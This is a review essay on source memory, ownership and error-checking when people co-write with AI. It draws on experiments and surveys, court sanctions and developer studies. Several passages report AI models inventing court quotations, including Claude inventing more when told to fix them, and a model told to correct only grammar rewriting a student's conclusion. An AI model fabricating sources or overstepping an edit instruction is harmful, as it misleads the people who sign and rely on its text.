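There is some direct evidence that people separate authorship from ownership. When Chi and colleagues asked people at the start how far they felt they had authored the AI's goals, the average answer was 36 out of 100. Their average ownership rating was 4.19, just over halfway up its scale. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the answers suggest that people felt more ownership of the goals than authorship. This makes it less surprising that ownership and source memory diverge, though it does not show how the two are related in the same person.

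None of the experiments described here reports both felt ownership and source memory over time.

| Experiment | When people rated ownership | What the researchers tested memory for |
|---|---|---|
| Zindulka and colleagues | Never | Who had each idea and wrote each sentence, after about six days |
| Draxler and colleagues, first study | In the writing session | How each postcard was made, after two days |
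| Chi and colleagues | At the start and after two weeks | What the goals were, after two weeks |
| Bergh and Vassar | Right after the tasks | What the tasks and code contained, at once and after 48 hours |

Draxler and colleagues came closest, but their memory test was secondary, and they reported its results only in a supplement. Bergh and Vassar found that students with ChatGPT remembered less about their work than students with Google. Right after the tasks, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately quote a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the Google group. But a student who can't quote a line may still know that ChatGPT wrote it.

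Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues and asking participants, straight after writing and again a week later, how much each idea and each sentence feels like theirs. If ownership rose over the week only for ideas whose source people had forgotten, forgetting would be the likely cause. If it was already high straight after writing for AI ideas that people had written out themselves, developing the ideas would be the better explanation.

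The answer matters because memory and ownership could affect checking in different ways. If the analyst checks the point about the port less carefully because she believes she thought of it, then what matters is her memory on the second Monday, not whether the memo felt less like hers a week earlier. If she checks points less carefully when she feels attached to them, AI help might even make her a stricter reader, since it usually weakens that attachment.

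Weaker attachment could also make the analyst care less about the memo. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, 73% of people who wrote their own goals acted on at least two of them within two weeks, compared with 47% of those whose goals came from the AI. Lower ownership statistically accounted for about a third of this effect. Acting on a goal is not the same as checking a memo, but an analyst who doesn't feel that a memo is hers may be less willing to spend ten minutes checking it against the supplier's website.

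## Do people check their own ideas less strictly?

Forgetting who thought of the port makes the memo worse only if the analyst checks the point less strictly when she believes it was hers. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have tested this with an AI model. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists showed people their own arguments but said that strangers had written them. Research on automation gives some reason to expect the opposite, because people sometimes check a machine's output less strictly than their own work.

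### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 Americans five short logic problems online. The experiment took about ten minutes and had four steps:

1. People chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reasons.
2. Right afterwards, they saw the problems again. Each came with a reminder of their own answer, and with a different answer and an argument for it from "another participant". They could keep their answer or change it.
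3. On the fourth problem, the researchers secretly switched the two. The reminder showed an answer that the person had not given, and the person's real answer and argument appeared as the other participant's.
4. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked people whether they had noticed it.

The false reminder showed the right answer to people who had originally got the fourth problem wrong, and the most common wrong answer to those who had got it right.

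The researchers took this method from experiments on "choice blindness". In one, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed people's answers to questions about morality. Many people missed the change and argued in detail for the opposite of what they had first said.

Trouche and colleagues ran a second, slightly longer experiment with 174 people. In both experiments, they left out everyone who said they had noticed the switch, because those people knew whose argument they were judging. That left 108 people in the first and 86 in the second.

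| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| **Of those who had not noticed:** | | |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer before | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer after | 62% | 64% |

More than half of these people rejected reasoning they had found good enough to write down a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are both more critical and more discerning when they think an argument is someone else's.

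The gain in correct answers makes people look better at judging their own arguments than they were. People who had been wrong saw the right answer in the false reminder, so they became right by rejecting their own argument. If people in the first experiment had rejected 56% of the arguments regardless of quality, the share of right answers would still have risen from 41% to about 51%. In the second experiment, it would have risen from 43% to about 51%. Only the remaining 11 to 13 percentage points of the gain are a sign of good judgement.

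The second experiment also shows how little people criticise an argument while they are producing it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. Of the 86 people who later missed the switch, 22% changed their answer to the fourth problem at this stage. They were no more likely to abandon a wrong answer (20%) than a right one (24%), and the share with the right answer fell from 53% to 43%. Practice is therefore a poor explanation for the later improvement, since a second look at the problem had not helped.

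### Were the people who missed the switch paying attention?

The researchers dropped about half of their participants, and those who remained may have been unusual. The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) suggested in Discover magazine that some of the people who missed the switch were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Consistent with this, 64% of people who had solved the problem in the first experiment noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second experiment, the figures were 61% and 30%.

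In both experiments, people who missed the switch rejected bad arguments about 25 percentage points more often than good ones. Inattention can't produce that difference, because people who click through without reading should reject both equally often. If some participants were inattentive, the difference among the others must have been larger. But each experiment had only about a hundred people left, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

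Inattention could still explain why people rejected so many arguments overall. To reject an argument, people only had to leave the reminder's answer unchanged, which somebody in a hurry would also do. The 56% and 58% are therefore weaker evidence of a critical attitude than the difference between good and bad arguments.

The researchers may also have dropped too many people. Of those who said they had noticed a switch, only 32% in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which of the five problems it had affected, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Some of them probably said yes because they had just read a description of the trick. Promising to pay everyone regardless of their answer made no difference, so fear of losing payment does not seem to have made others hide that they had noticed.

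### Ownership or disagreement?

This result is harder to apply to co-writing because the switch changed two beliefs at once. People came to think that the argument was a stranger's and that they disagreed with it, since the reminder presented a different answer as their own.

Whether people agree with a conclusion could explain much of the effect. Trouche and colleagues cite older research in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted most arguments for it and barely distinguished good ones from bad ones. They expect this to happen with other people's arguments too. They think people are lenient with their own reasoning largely because they always agree with its conclusions.

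The analyst agreed with the point about the port when she picked it from the chatbot's list. If agreement is what makes people lenient, she would check the point less strictly on the second Monday even if she remembered where it came from, and forgetting the source would do no further harm. The experiments by Jakesch and Williams-Ceci add to this worry, because people who write with an opinionated assistant move towards its views and so agree with more of what it suggests.

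Some people in the same experiments also let an error stand that they wrongly believed was theirs, which is closer to what the analyst does when she signs. The false reminder had attributed to them an answer they never gave. Of the 81 people across both experiments who had originally been right and missed the switch, 34 (42%) kept the wrong answer in the reminder, even though their own correct reasoning was on the screen.

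The 42% figure has no baseline for comparison. Some of these people might have preferred the same wrong answer if it had come from a stranger or a chatbot, since it was the most popular mistake. The figure shows that false ownership and missed errors can occur together, but not that false ownership causes people to miss errors.

### Finding mistakes in one's own text

Many writers believe their own work is harder to proofread than somebody else's. If they are right, one possible reason is that they know the text so well that they see what they expect instead of what is on the page. Another is that they trust the text because they wrote it. Only the second reason depends on who they believe wrote the text.

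In 1993, psychologists tried to separate the effects of familiarity and authorship on proofreading. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they looked for errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in one of three texts: their own essay, an unfamiliar essay by another student, or another student's essay that they had already studied in an error-free version. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in the unfamiliar ones, but more in the essays they had studied, so some familiarity helped.

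In a second experiment, the researchers waited two weeks before the proofreading. They concluded that people proofread their own texts badly because they know them extremely well, rather than because of authorship itself.

Even the basic effect, that people proofread their own writing less well, may be small. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, a 2022 paper, describes two experiments that tracked people's eyes while they read. The first found no disadvantage for people's own writing. In the second, people studied their own texts to become overfamiliar with them, and the experiment found a weak disadvantage that could have been chance.

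These results give little support to the idea that writers miss errors because they believe a text is their own. The analyst wrote out the sentence about the port and has reread it, so she knows it equally well whether or not she remembers who suggested the port. Familiarity would therefore affect her checking in the same way in both cases.

Proofreading is also different from checking facts. In the eye-tracking experiments, people missed more wrong words than misspellings, presumably because a wrong word looks normal. A false claim about a warehouse contains no wrong word, so the analyst could read it with full attention and notice nothing odd. She would find the mistake only by comparing the sentence with the supplier's website.

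If overfamiliarity hides errors, leaving the memo alone for a week should help the analyst notice them. But during that week she may also forget which ideas came from the chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in one experiment, so it is unclear whether waiting helps or harms on balance.

### When people check the machine least

The arguments and essays in these experiments came from the participants or from other people. Testing the claim about co-writing requires comparing how people check their own ideas with how they check an AI model's, which may differ from how they check a stranger's. A stranger's argument can make people want to win by finding the flaw, but they may treat a machine's suggestion like a reading from an instrument, which people tend to act on.

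Research on automation bias shows how strong this tendency can be. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students did a simplified flying task. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on the map, and responded when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenter told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

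Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, or about two in three, and 23% followed all six.

The students underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time, but they still failed to check it. Overestimating its accuracy therefore doesn't explain why they followed it. An analyst who says she distrusts chatbots might likewise accept a reasonable-looking suggestion without checking it.

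If the analyst treats a chatbot as these students treated their aid, she might check its point about the port more carefully after misremembering it as her own. The memory error would then help keep mistakes out of the memo.

The flight results may not carry over. The students had several tasks at once and only seconds to respond, so relying on the aid saved them effort they needed elsewhere. They also made more correct responses than students without it (89 out of 100, compared with 84). The analyst, by contrast, can take ten minutes to look up a port. The aid also gave only short commands, whereas a chatbot gives reasons that a reader can examine.

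Research on current AI models suggests that people defer to them, though not blindly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a paper from July 2026, reports that people do this even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. An analyst who would have admitted she didn't know where the warehouses ship from may not admit it once a chatbot has given her an answer.

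*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people who answered questions with a language model's help, found that they moved towards the model's guess less when it was wrong than when it was right. Some also saw arguments the model had written for both possible answers. They moved about a third less towards its guess than the others did, and were more accurate when it was wrong. People with the model were still no more accurate than the model alone. Participants evidently had some ability to tell when the model was wrong, and used it more when they saw arguments against its answer, but the analyst saw no arguments against the port.

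### Being answerable for the result

Automation bias can be reduced. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried to reduce it by making people feel accountable for what they did. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

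This worked less well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. These pilots may have been more careful people to begin with, so the result doesn't show that feeling accountable causes careful checking.

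Mosier and colleagues report that some pilots in that experiment, when explaining their decisions, "remembered" seeing signals that they had expected but that had not been there. People can also misremember whether they checked something. The analyst might remember looking up the port because she normally looks up that sort of thing.

Accountability makes the effects of source confusion hard to predict. The analyst signs the whole memo and answers for all of it. If she feels equally responsible for every idea in it, mistaking the chatbot's idea for her own should not change how much she checks it. But she may feel more exposed by her own mistake than by one she could blame on a chatbot, and then believing that the port was her idea would make her check it more. The pilots' results suggest that her sense of responsibility matters more than her signature.

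### Liking a text less is not the same as finding its errors

The best-known evidence that people are harder on AI comes from studies of AI labels. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 people rated creative writing. People gave a text lower ratings when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, apparently because people felt the work was less authentic.

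The experiments can't show that people read AI text more critically and so catch more of its mistakes. Everyone read the same text whatever the label said, and Raj told PsyPost that the study was not a test of the quality of AI writing. The poems and stories had no mistakes for a critical reader to find, so the lower ratings reflect a change in taste rather than better detection.

People who rate a text lower don't necessarily put more effort into reading it. In an experiment by Martin Abel of Bowdoin College, 654 people read part of a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. They rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

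A better test uses both true and false texts. If a label makes people check more carefully, it should lower their trust in the false texts but not in the true ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found instead that among 4,976 people in the US and UK, an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. This general suspicion is of little use for finding a single false claim in a memo.

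Labeling posts as AI-generated did more harm in a Chinese experiment. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people eight health posts, four correct and four false, all written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice at the top saying that the content was AI-generated. The notice made correct posts less credible and false posts more credible, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

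Lin and Zhang had deliberately chosen correct posts that most people found believable and false ones that most people doubted. The notice therefore moved ratings of both kinds of post towards the middle. People may have relied less on what a post said when they could see the notice, though the experiment did not test this explanation. It used only eight posts on two topics, so the result might differ for other false claims.

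In another experiment, labelling messages as AI-written did not change how persuasive they were. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes, labelled as the work of an AI or of a human expert. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points regardless of the label, although most people believed the label. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) likewise found that people's ability to identify a text as AI-written seemed independent of how they judged its credibility.

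This weakens the claim about source confusion. The analyst lost very little by forgetting that the port came from the chatbot if remembering would have made her like the point a little less but would not have led her to check the supplier's website.

Metzger and colleagues point out that label experiments draw people's attention to the source just as they are judging the text. On the second Monday, nothing in the memo draws the analyst's attention to the source.

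### The nearest experiments with AI text

Two experiments varied what people knew about a text's source and measured what they then did to the text, but the results differed.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports a study in which 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts, written either by GPT-4o or by the papers' own authors. Half of the editors knew the source of their abstracts. Editors could earn a $15 bonus, equal to their basic pay, if at least two of three reviewers, who did not know the source, accepted an edited abstract.

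| Who wrote the abstract | Did the editor know? | Characters changed, on average | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

People who knew that an AI had written the abstract changed slightly less of it, though the difference could be chance. People changed significantly less when they knew that a person had written it, perhaps because they were reluctant to interfere with a colleague's work. If writers are stricter with AI text, this experiment should have shown some sign of it.

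However, the reviewers accepted 77.3% of the AI abstracts whose editors had known the source, compared with 70.6% of the other AI abstracts. That difference could also be due to chance (p = .081), but it would fit editors making fewer but better changes when they knew the source. The number of characters changed is a crude measure of care. The experiment also can't show whether knowing the source helps people find mistakes, because it contained no planted errors and the researchers had checked the material behind the AI abstracts for accuracy.

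The code in the other experiment did contain errors. Researchers asked 28 programmers, mostly students, to check and repair three Java programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written parts of each program from prompts that the researchers had designed to produce typical mistakes. The researchers told half of the programmers that an AI had written the code. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 never realised it.

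The programmers who knew about the AI searched the code more and were better at finding and fixing the mistakes, but they also had a heavier mental workload. This is the most direct support for the idea that remembering an AI source leads to better checking. However, it is a single experiment with 14 people in each group. Programmers may also expect particular kinds of mistakes from a coding tool, while the analyst has no such expectations about a chatbot's business advice.

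Neither experiment included text that people believed was their own. A programmer who doesn't know that an AI wrote the code is in a different position from one who believes they wrote it themselves. Studies of writers who approve AI text about their own opinions are closer to the case of the analyst's signature, but those writers knew that the text came from an AI.

### The experiment that would decide it

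To find out whether writers miss more errors in AI ideas that they mistake for their own, researchers would have to vary who had an idea independently of who the writer believes had it. Half of the ideas would come from the writer and half from an AI model. Within each half, the writer would believe that some ideas were her own and others were the AI's. Some ideas would contain a factual error, and researchers would measure the share of these errors that writers find. As of early December 2026, no published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

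The chatbot session could follow the method of Zindulka and colleagues. A week later, participants would check their texts for mistakes, with access to the documents they needed. The simplest version would rely on natural memory errors and compare the AI ideas people claimed as their own with those they correctly attributed to the AI. But people are more likely to claim ideas they have developed, which are also the ideas they know best and have worked on most. If they missed more errors in the claimed ideas, this design couldn't show whether the cause was the mistaken memory, their familiarity with the ideas or the work they had put in.

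Random labels would solve this problem. While people were checking, a note beside each idea would say "your idea" or "suggested by the AI", and the note would be false half of the time. Trouche and colleagues used the same kind of deception. The rival explanations predict different results:

| If this is what matters | People should miss the most errors in |
|---|---|
| Leniency towards one's own ideas | Ideas with the label "your idea", whoever had them |
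| Automation bias | Ideas with the label "suggested by the AI", whoever had them |
| Familiarity | Ideas they worked on most, whatever the label |
| Agreement | Ideas they agreed with most, whatever the label |

A third label, "suggested by another participant", would connect the results to the older research. If people were stricter with another participant's ideas than with their own, but no stricter with an AI's, then Trouche and colleagues' finding would hold for ideas from other people but not for co-writing with an AI.

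The researchers would also need to include many correct statements and count how often people wrongly object to them. Someone who marks every sentence as doubtful will find every error, and a label that merely made people suspicious would also lead them to find more errors. People who are checking more carefully find more errors without raising more false alarms.

It is hard to plant errors in ideas that people had themselves. If researchers changed a fact in the finished text, the writer might notice because she remembered the original version, but she would have no such memory to help her spot an error in the AI's suggestion. One solution is to give everyone a folder of background documents at the start, a few of which contain false statements, and have the chatbot draw on the same folder. A false statement could then enter the text through either the writer or the chatbot. A week later,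 people would get a corrected folder to check their text against.

Many people would probably notice that the labels were false, as about half did in the experiments with logic problems. Excluding these people would again remove those with the best memories. Analysing everybody by the label they saw would be safer, because it would keep the groups comparable, though it would make any effect look smaller. A week's delay should make the false labels harder to notice, since people in the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues were already wrong about the source of most of the AI ideas they had written out themselves.

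Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose people find 60% of the errors in ideas with one label and 50% in ideas with the other. If the checks were independent, researchers would need nearly 400 checks of an error under each label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each participant saw two errors under each label, that would take about 200 people, roughly as many as Zindulka and colleagues recruited.

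The average effect could be zero even if the effects were opposite for writers who trust themselves more than a chatbot and writers who trust the chatbot more. Before people exchange any ideas with the chatbot, the researchers would therefore have to ask them whether they would be more likely to look up their own facts or the chatbot's.

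## How writers review AI text they are about to sign

Suppose the analyst had asked the chatbot to write the whole memo and had signed it the same afternoon. She would know that the chatbot wrote it, so source confusion could not weaken her review. If writers miss errors in AI text even in this situation, a missed error is not evidence that the writer forgot where the text came from.

The most detailed evidence comes from Paul Röttger and three colleagues, who asked people to approve AI paragraphs about their own political opinions. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports five preregistered studies with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers, all in the UK.

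### Approving a paragraph about one's own opinion

In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They did the same four things for each proposal:

1. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. They received a paragraph by an AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o), which had seen either their rating, their reasons or their paragraph.
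3. They edited the AI paragraph until they felt that it reflected their opinion.
4. They chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

Writers edited the AI paragraph 23% of the time. Most of these edits were small, and the typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

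A careful writer might leave a paragraph unchanged because the AI had expressed the writer's opinion well. But in a third of cases, the model was given only a number, such as 70 out of 100, and had to make up the reasons. Writers still edited fewer than 30% of these paragraphs and preferred most of them to their own. The analyst did something similar when she took the port from the chatbot's list, but she then rewrote it.

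### What readers saw in the approved text

A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that an AI had written any of them. In the main analysis, the researchers left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have used the AI's. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes. The table shows some of the results, all on scales from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral for acceptance.

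| How the AI paragraph differed from the writer's own | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

With AI, writers also seemed 7.8 points more confident, which they generally liked, and 0.8 points less open to changing their minds, which they didn't like. So they had approved text that changed how their views came across in ways they said they didn't want.

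The shift towards extreme opinions is small and is only an average, so many writers may have approved text that stated their position accurately. However, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what writers had said about themselves, for example about how confident they were, and found that the impressions were less accurate when readers had seen the AI version. Many writers believed the AI paragraphs were more accurate than their own. They may have been partly right, since a paragraph can explain someone's reasons more fully and yet exaggerate how strongly they hold the opinion.

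Writers can miss changes that AI makes to their meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude model, told to correct only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The model had also seen an expert's comments on the essay, which may have encouraged it to change more than the grammar. A student skimming the new sentence could easily agree with it and miss that it was more certain than the original.

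Changes like this can affect readers. In another of the UK studies, 802 readers could send part of a 20p sum to the writer of a paragraph, knowing that the writer would receive three times that amount and could send some back. On average, they sent 1.56p more to writers who had used AI, which suggests that they trusted those writers more. In a further study with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs written without AI.

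Both advantages were greatest when the AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself makes readers more trusting and easier to persuade. But the AI changed those impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of the advantage may come from comparing good prose with poor prose. In either case, the purchasing committee might trust the analyst's memo more because an AI had improved it, even if nobody had checked its facts.

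A distorted tone differs from a factual error like the one about the port. The political paragraphs contained no planted mistakes, so the studies can't show how many false statements writers would miss. They show how readily people approve AI text about their own opinions, on which they are the best authority.

### Agreement, effort or a deliberate trade

The writers in these studies had written their own paragraph a few minutes earlier, and the instructions described the other one as AI-written, so they were not confused about the source. Light review can therefore happen without source confusion, and a remedy that only restored the analyst's memory of who wrote what might leave her reviewing as lightly as these writers did. There are at least three other explanations for their light review.

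Many writers probably approved the text because they agreed with it. The model was given the writer's position, so its text usually took her side, and someone who supports a proposal tends to agree with each sentence in its favour. But checking for agreement doesn't show a writer whether the paragraph as a whole is more extreme than her own view. Some writers may also have come to agree with a paragraph by reading it, since Bhat and colleagues note that AI text can change people's opinions.

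People may be more willing to accept text that reads well. In the experiment on scientific abstracts in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, editors who didn't know the source changed less of an abstract when they found it more readable, and they rated the AI abstracts as slightly more readable than the human ones. However, a smaller analysis of the AI abstracts alone found no link between readability and editing after controlling for the editors' confidence, education and other differences. Editors with doctorates changed more of the AI abstracts than of the human ones, while editors on average did the opposite, so expertise may make people less willing to accept fluent text without changes.

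Writers may have edited so little to save effort, since they were paid participants who could move on whenever they liked. But saving effort does not explain well why they preferred the AI paragraph, because they had already written their own and choosing it would have taken no extra effort.

The last possibility is that writers knew the AI had changed how they came across and accepted this in exchange for clearer prose. Röttger and colleagues tested whether ignorance was the problem with a new group of 669 writers. Most had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing between the AI paragraph and their own. Some read that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and others read both. A control group saw no message and edited 23.1% of the paragraphs.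 None of the messages reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That may go too far, because the message described only what AI tends to do in general. A writer could believe it, reread her paragraph and still not notice that it sounded more extreme than she was. Each message also went to only about 150 to 190 people, too few to rule out a small effect. A better test would show writers how strangers had read their particular paragraph.

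A study with 769 writers offers more evidence of a tradeoff between preserving writers' positions and producing text they prefer. Telling the AI model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help. The researchers then had the model produce several versions, used two other models to predict how extreme readers would find each version and the writer's own paragraph, and picked the version with the closest predicted rating to the writer's. This reduced the unwanted shift from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%.

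Writers apparently cared more about seeming confident, clear and knowledgeable than about having text that matched their position. These paragraphs matched their position better but made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI versions did, and writers didn't like them more. It is less certain that writers made this trade-off deliberately, because they saw only one AI version for each proposal and couldn't compare a clearer paragraph with a more faithful one.

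There is better evidence that people knowingly give up their own voice. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a small OpenAI model. About half of these had the model write much of the text. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but were about as satisfied, so they evidently noticed the loss and accepted it. Because they chose to rely on the model, they may have cared less about their voice to begin with.

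Essays by the Americans who used AI were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those of people without it, whereas the British writers came across as more extreme. This may be because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, while the Americans could ask it for whatever they liked. Either way, writers can't correct for the AI's influence by assuming that it always exaggerates their views.

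### Invented quotations in court

Writers in an online study have little to lose, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check more carefully when their work or reputation is at stake. Lawyers have both at stake when they sign a court filing. Language models sometimes invent court cases or quotations, factual errors that a lawyer can find by looking up the case.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on AI in legal research, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving material invented by AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes only the failures that somebody noticed, so it can't show how many lawyers found the inventions before filing, or what share of AI-assisted filings contain them.

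In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said he had written the first drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the result through other AI tools to check for errors. He had not read the enhanced briefs before filing them, and said he hadn't known that AI models invent sources. The court ordered him to pay $10,000, according to its opinion, reprinted in the American Public Transportation Association's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025). A lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's report on the case said of the final check, "I looked at the format, not the content".

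The lawyer didn't read the quotations in the briefs, so he never judged whether each one was his or ChatGPT's. The case shows that a person can sign a document that nobody has reviewed. We can't tell from it how well he would have remembered the source of each passage, though source confusion might be expected in briefs that mixed a person's own text with an AI's.

A Louisiana case from May 2026 is more telling because the lawyer knew that AI had written the text and that it contained errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on a law blog, quotes the court's account of *Brooks v. Lowe's*. One of the plaintiff's lawyers had Claude write a brief and gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations in it. The lawyer pointed out the errors and told Claude to correct them, but Claude invented more. He filed this second version without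 reviewing it, and the judge fined him $1,000.

This lawyer knew that an AI had written the brief and had just seen proof that it made things up, so remembering the source better would not have helped him. Automation bias could explain his failure to check, as could wanting to be finished, but the court's account doesn't establish which it was. A single case can't show how common this is, but it does show that a professional can fail to check AI text despite knowing its source and the risk.

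### Code and the developer who asked for it

Software developers who use AI are in a similar position, since the person who asks for the code often decides whether it is good enough. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found this in most of its accounts from scientists who program with AI. Of 55 respondents, 24 said they checked code by running it, which can miss wrong calculations that produce no error message. Only seven relied on that check alone.

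For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That last figure includes anyone to whom this had happened even once, and the survey didn't ask how often the developers' own code had bugs, so it sounds worse than it is.

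More experienced developers reported reading more carefully. About 10–13% of developers with up to seven years of programming experience said they read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. Developers who read more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (rank correlation of −.53).

Developers who said they read code carefully were less likely to say that using AI had reduced their sense of owning it (−.46). We might expect the opposite if people were lenient with whatever feels like their own. Reading code closely may make it feel like one's own, and if so, a strong sense of ownership could be a sign that someone has checked the code. But the developers described their own habits, so those who see themselves as conscientious might have reported both careful reading and ownership, whatever they actually did. The survey also measured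 ownership, not source memory.

Effort is a more convincing explanation here than in the political studies. One scientist in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* said of AI code that the longer and more complicated the work became, "the less I read it". Developers also seem to save their effort for code where more is at stake. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of AI assistants and security, several said they reviewed code for customers or live systems more rigorously than internal or experimental code. An internal memo like the analyst's might also get a less rigorous review.

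Developers increasingly use coding agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps and may stop to ask permission, for example to run a command that could delete files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use them. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely, so careful review of one kind of output evidently does not guarantee careful review of another.

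Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and tire of approving requests, so this doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless. But the finding is consistent with the pop-up warning result, where knowing about a problem in general did not lead people to look for it in the text in front of them.

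None of these surveys tested whether developers remembered which code was theirs. When developers decide whether to approve an agent's request, they are very unlikely to mistake it for their own idea, because it is on the screen in front of them.

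## What misattribution costs a human check, in numbers

Many writers review text only lightly even when they know an AI wrote it, so they would miss plenty of errors even if they never forgot its source. Two small models illustrate how many more errors they might miss by forgetting. Most of the numbers in both are invented, because nobody has measured the quantities that matter most.

### Errors that pass because the writer checks differently

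Suppose a writer's memos contain E factual errors, all of them in ideas that came from an AI. By the time she reviews the memos, she takes a share m of those ideas for her own. She catches a share a of the errors in ideas she knows are the AI's, and a share s of the errors in ideas she believes are hers. The number she misses is:

missed errors = E × [(1 − m)(1 − a) + m(1 − s)]

The first term counts the errors she misses in ideas she correctly attributes to the AI, and the second counts those she misses in ideas she has claimed as her own.

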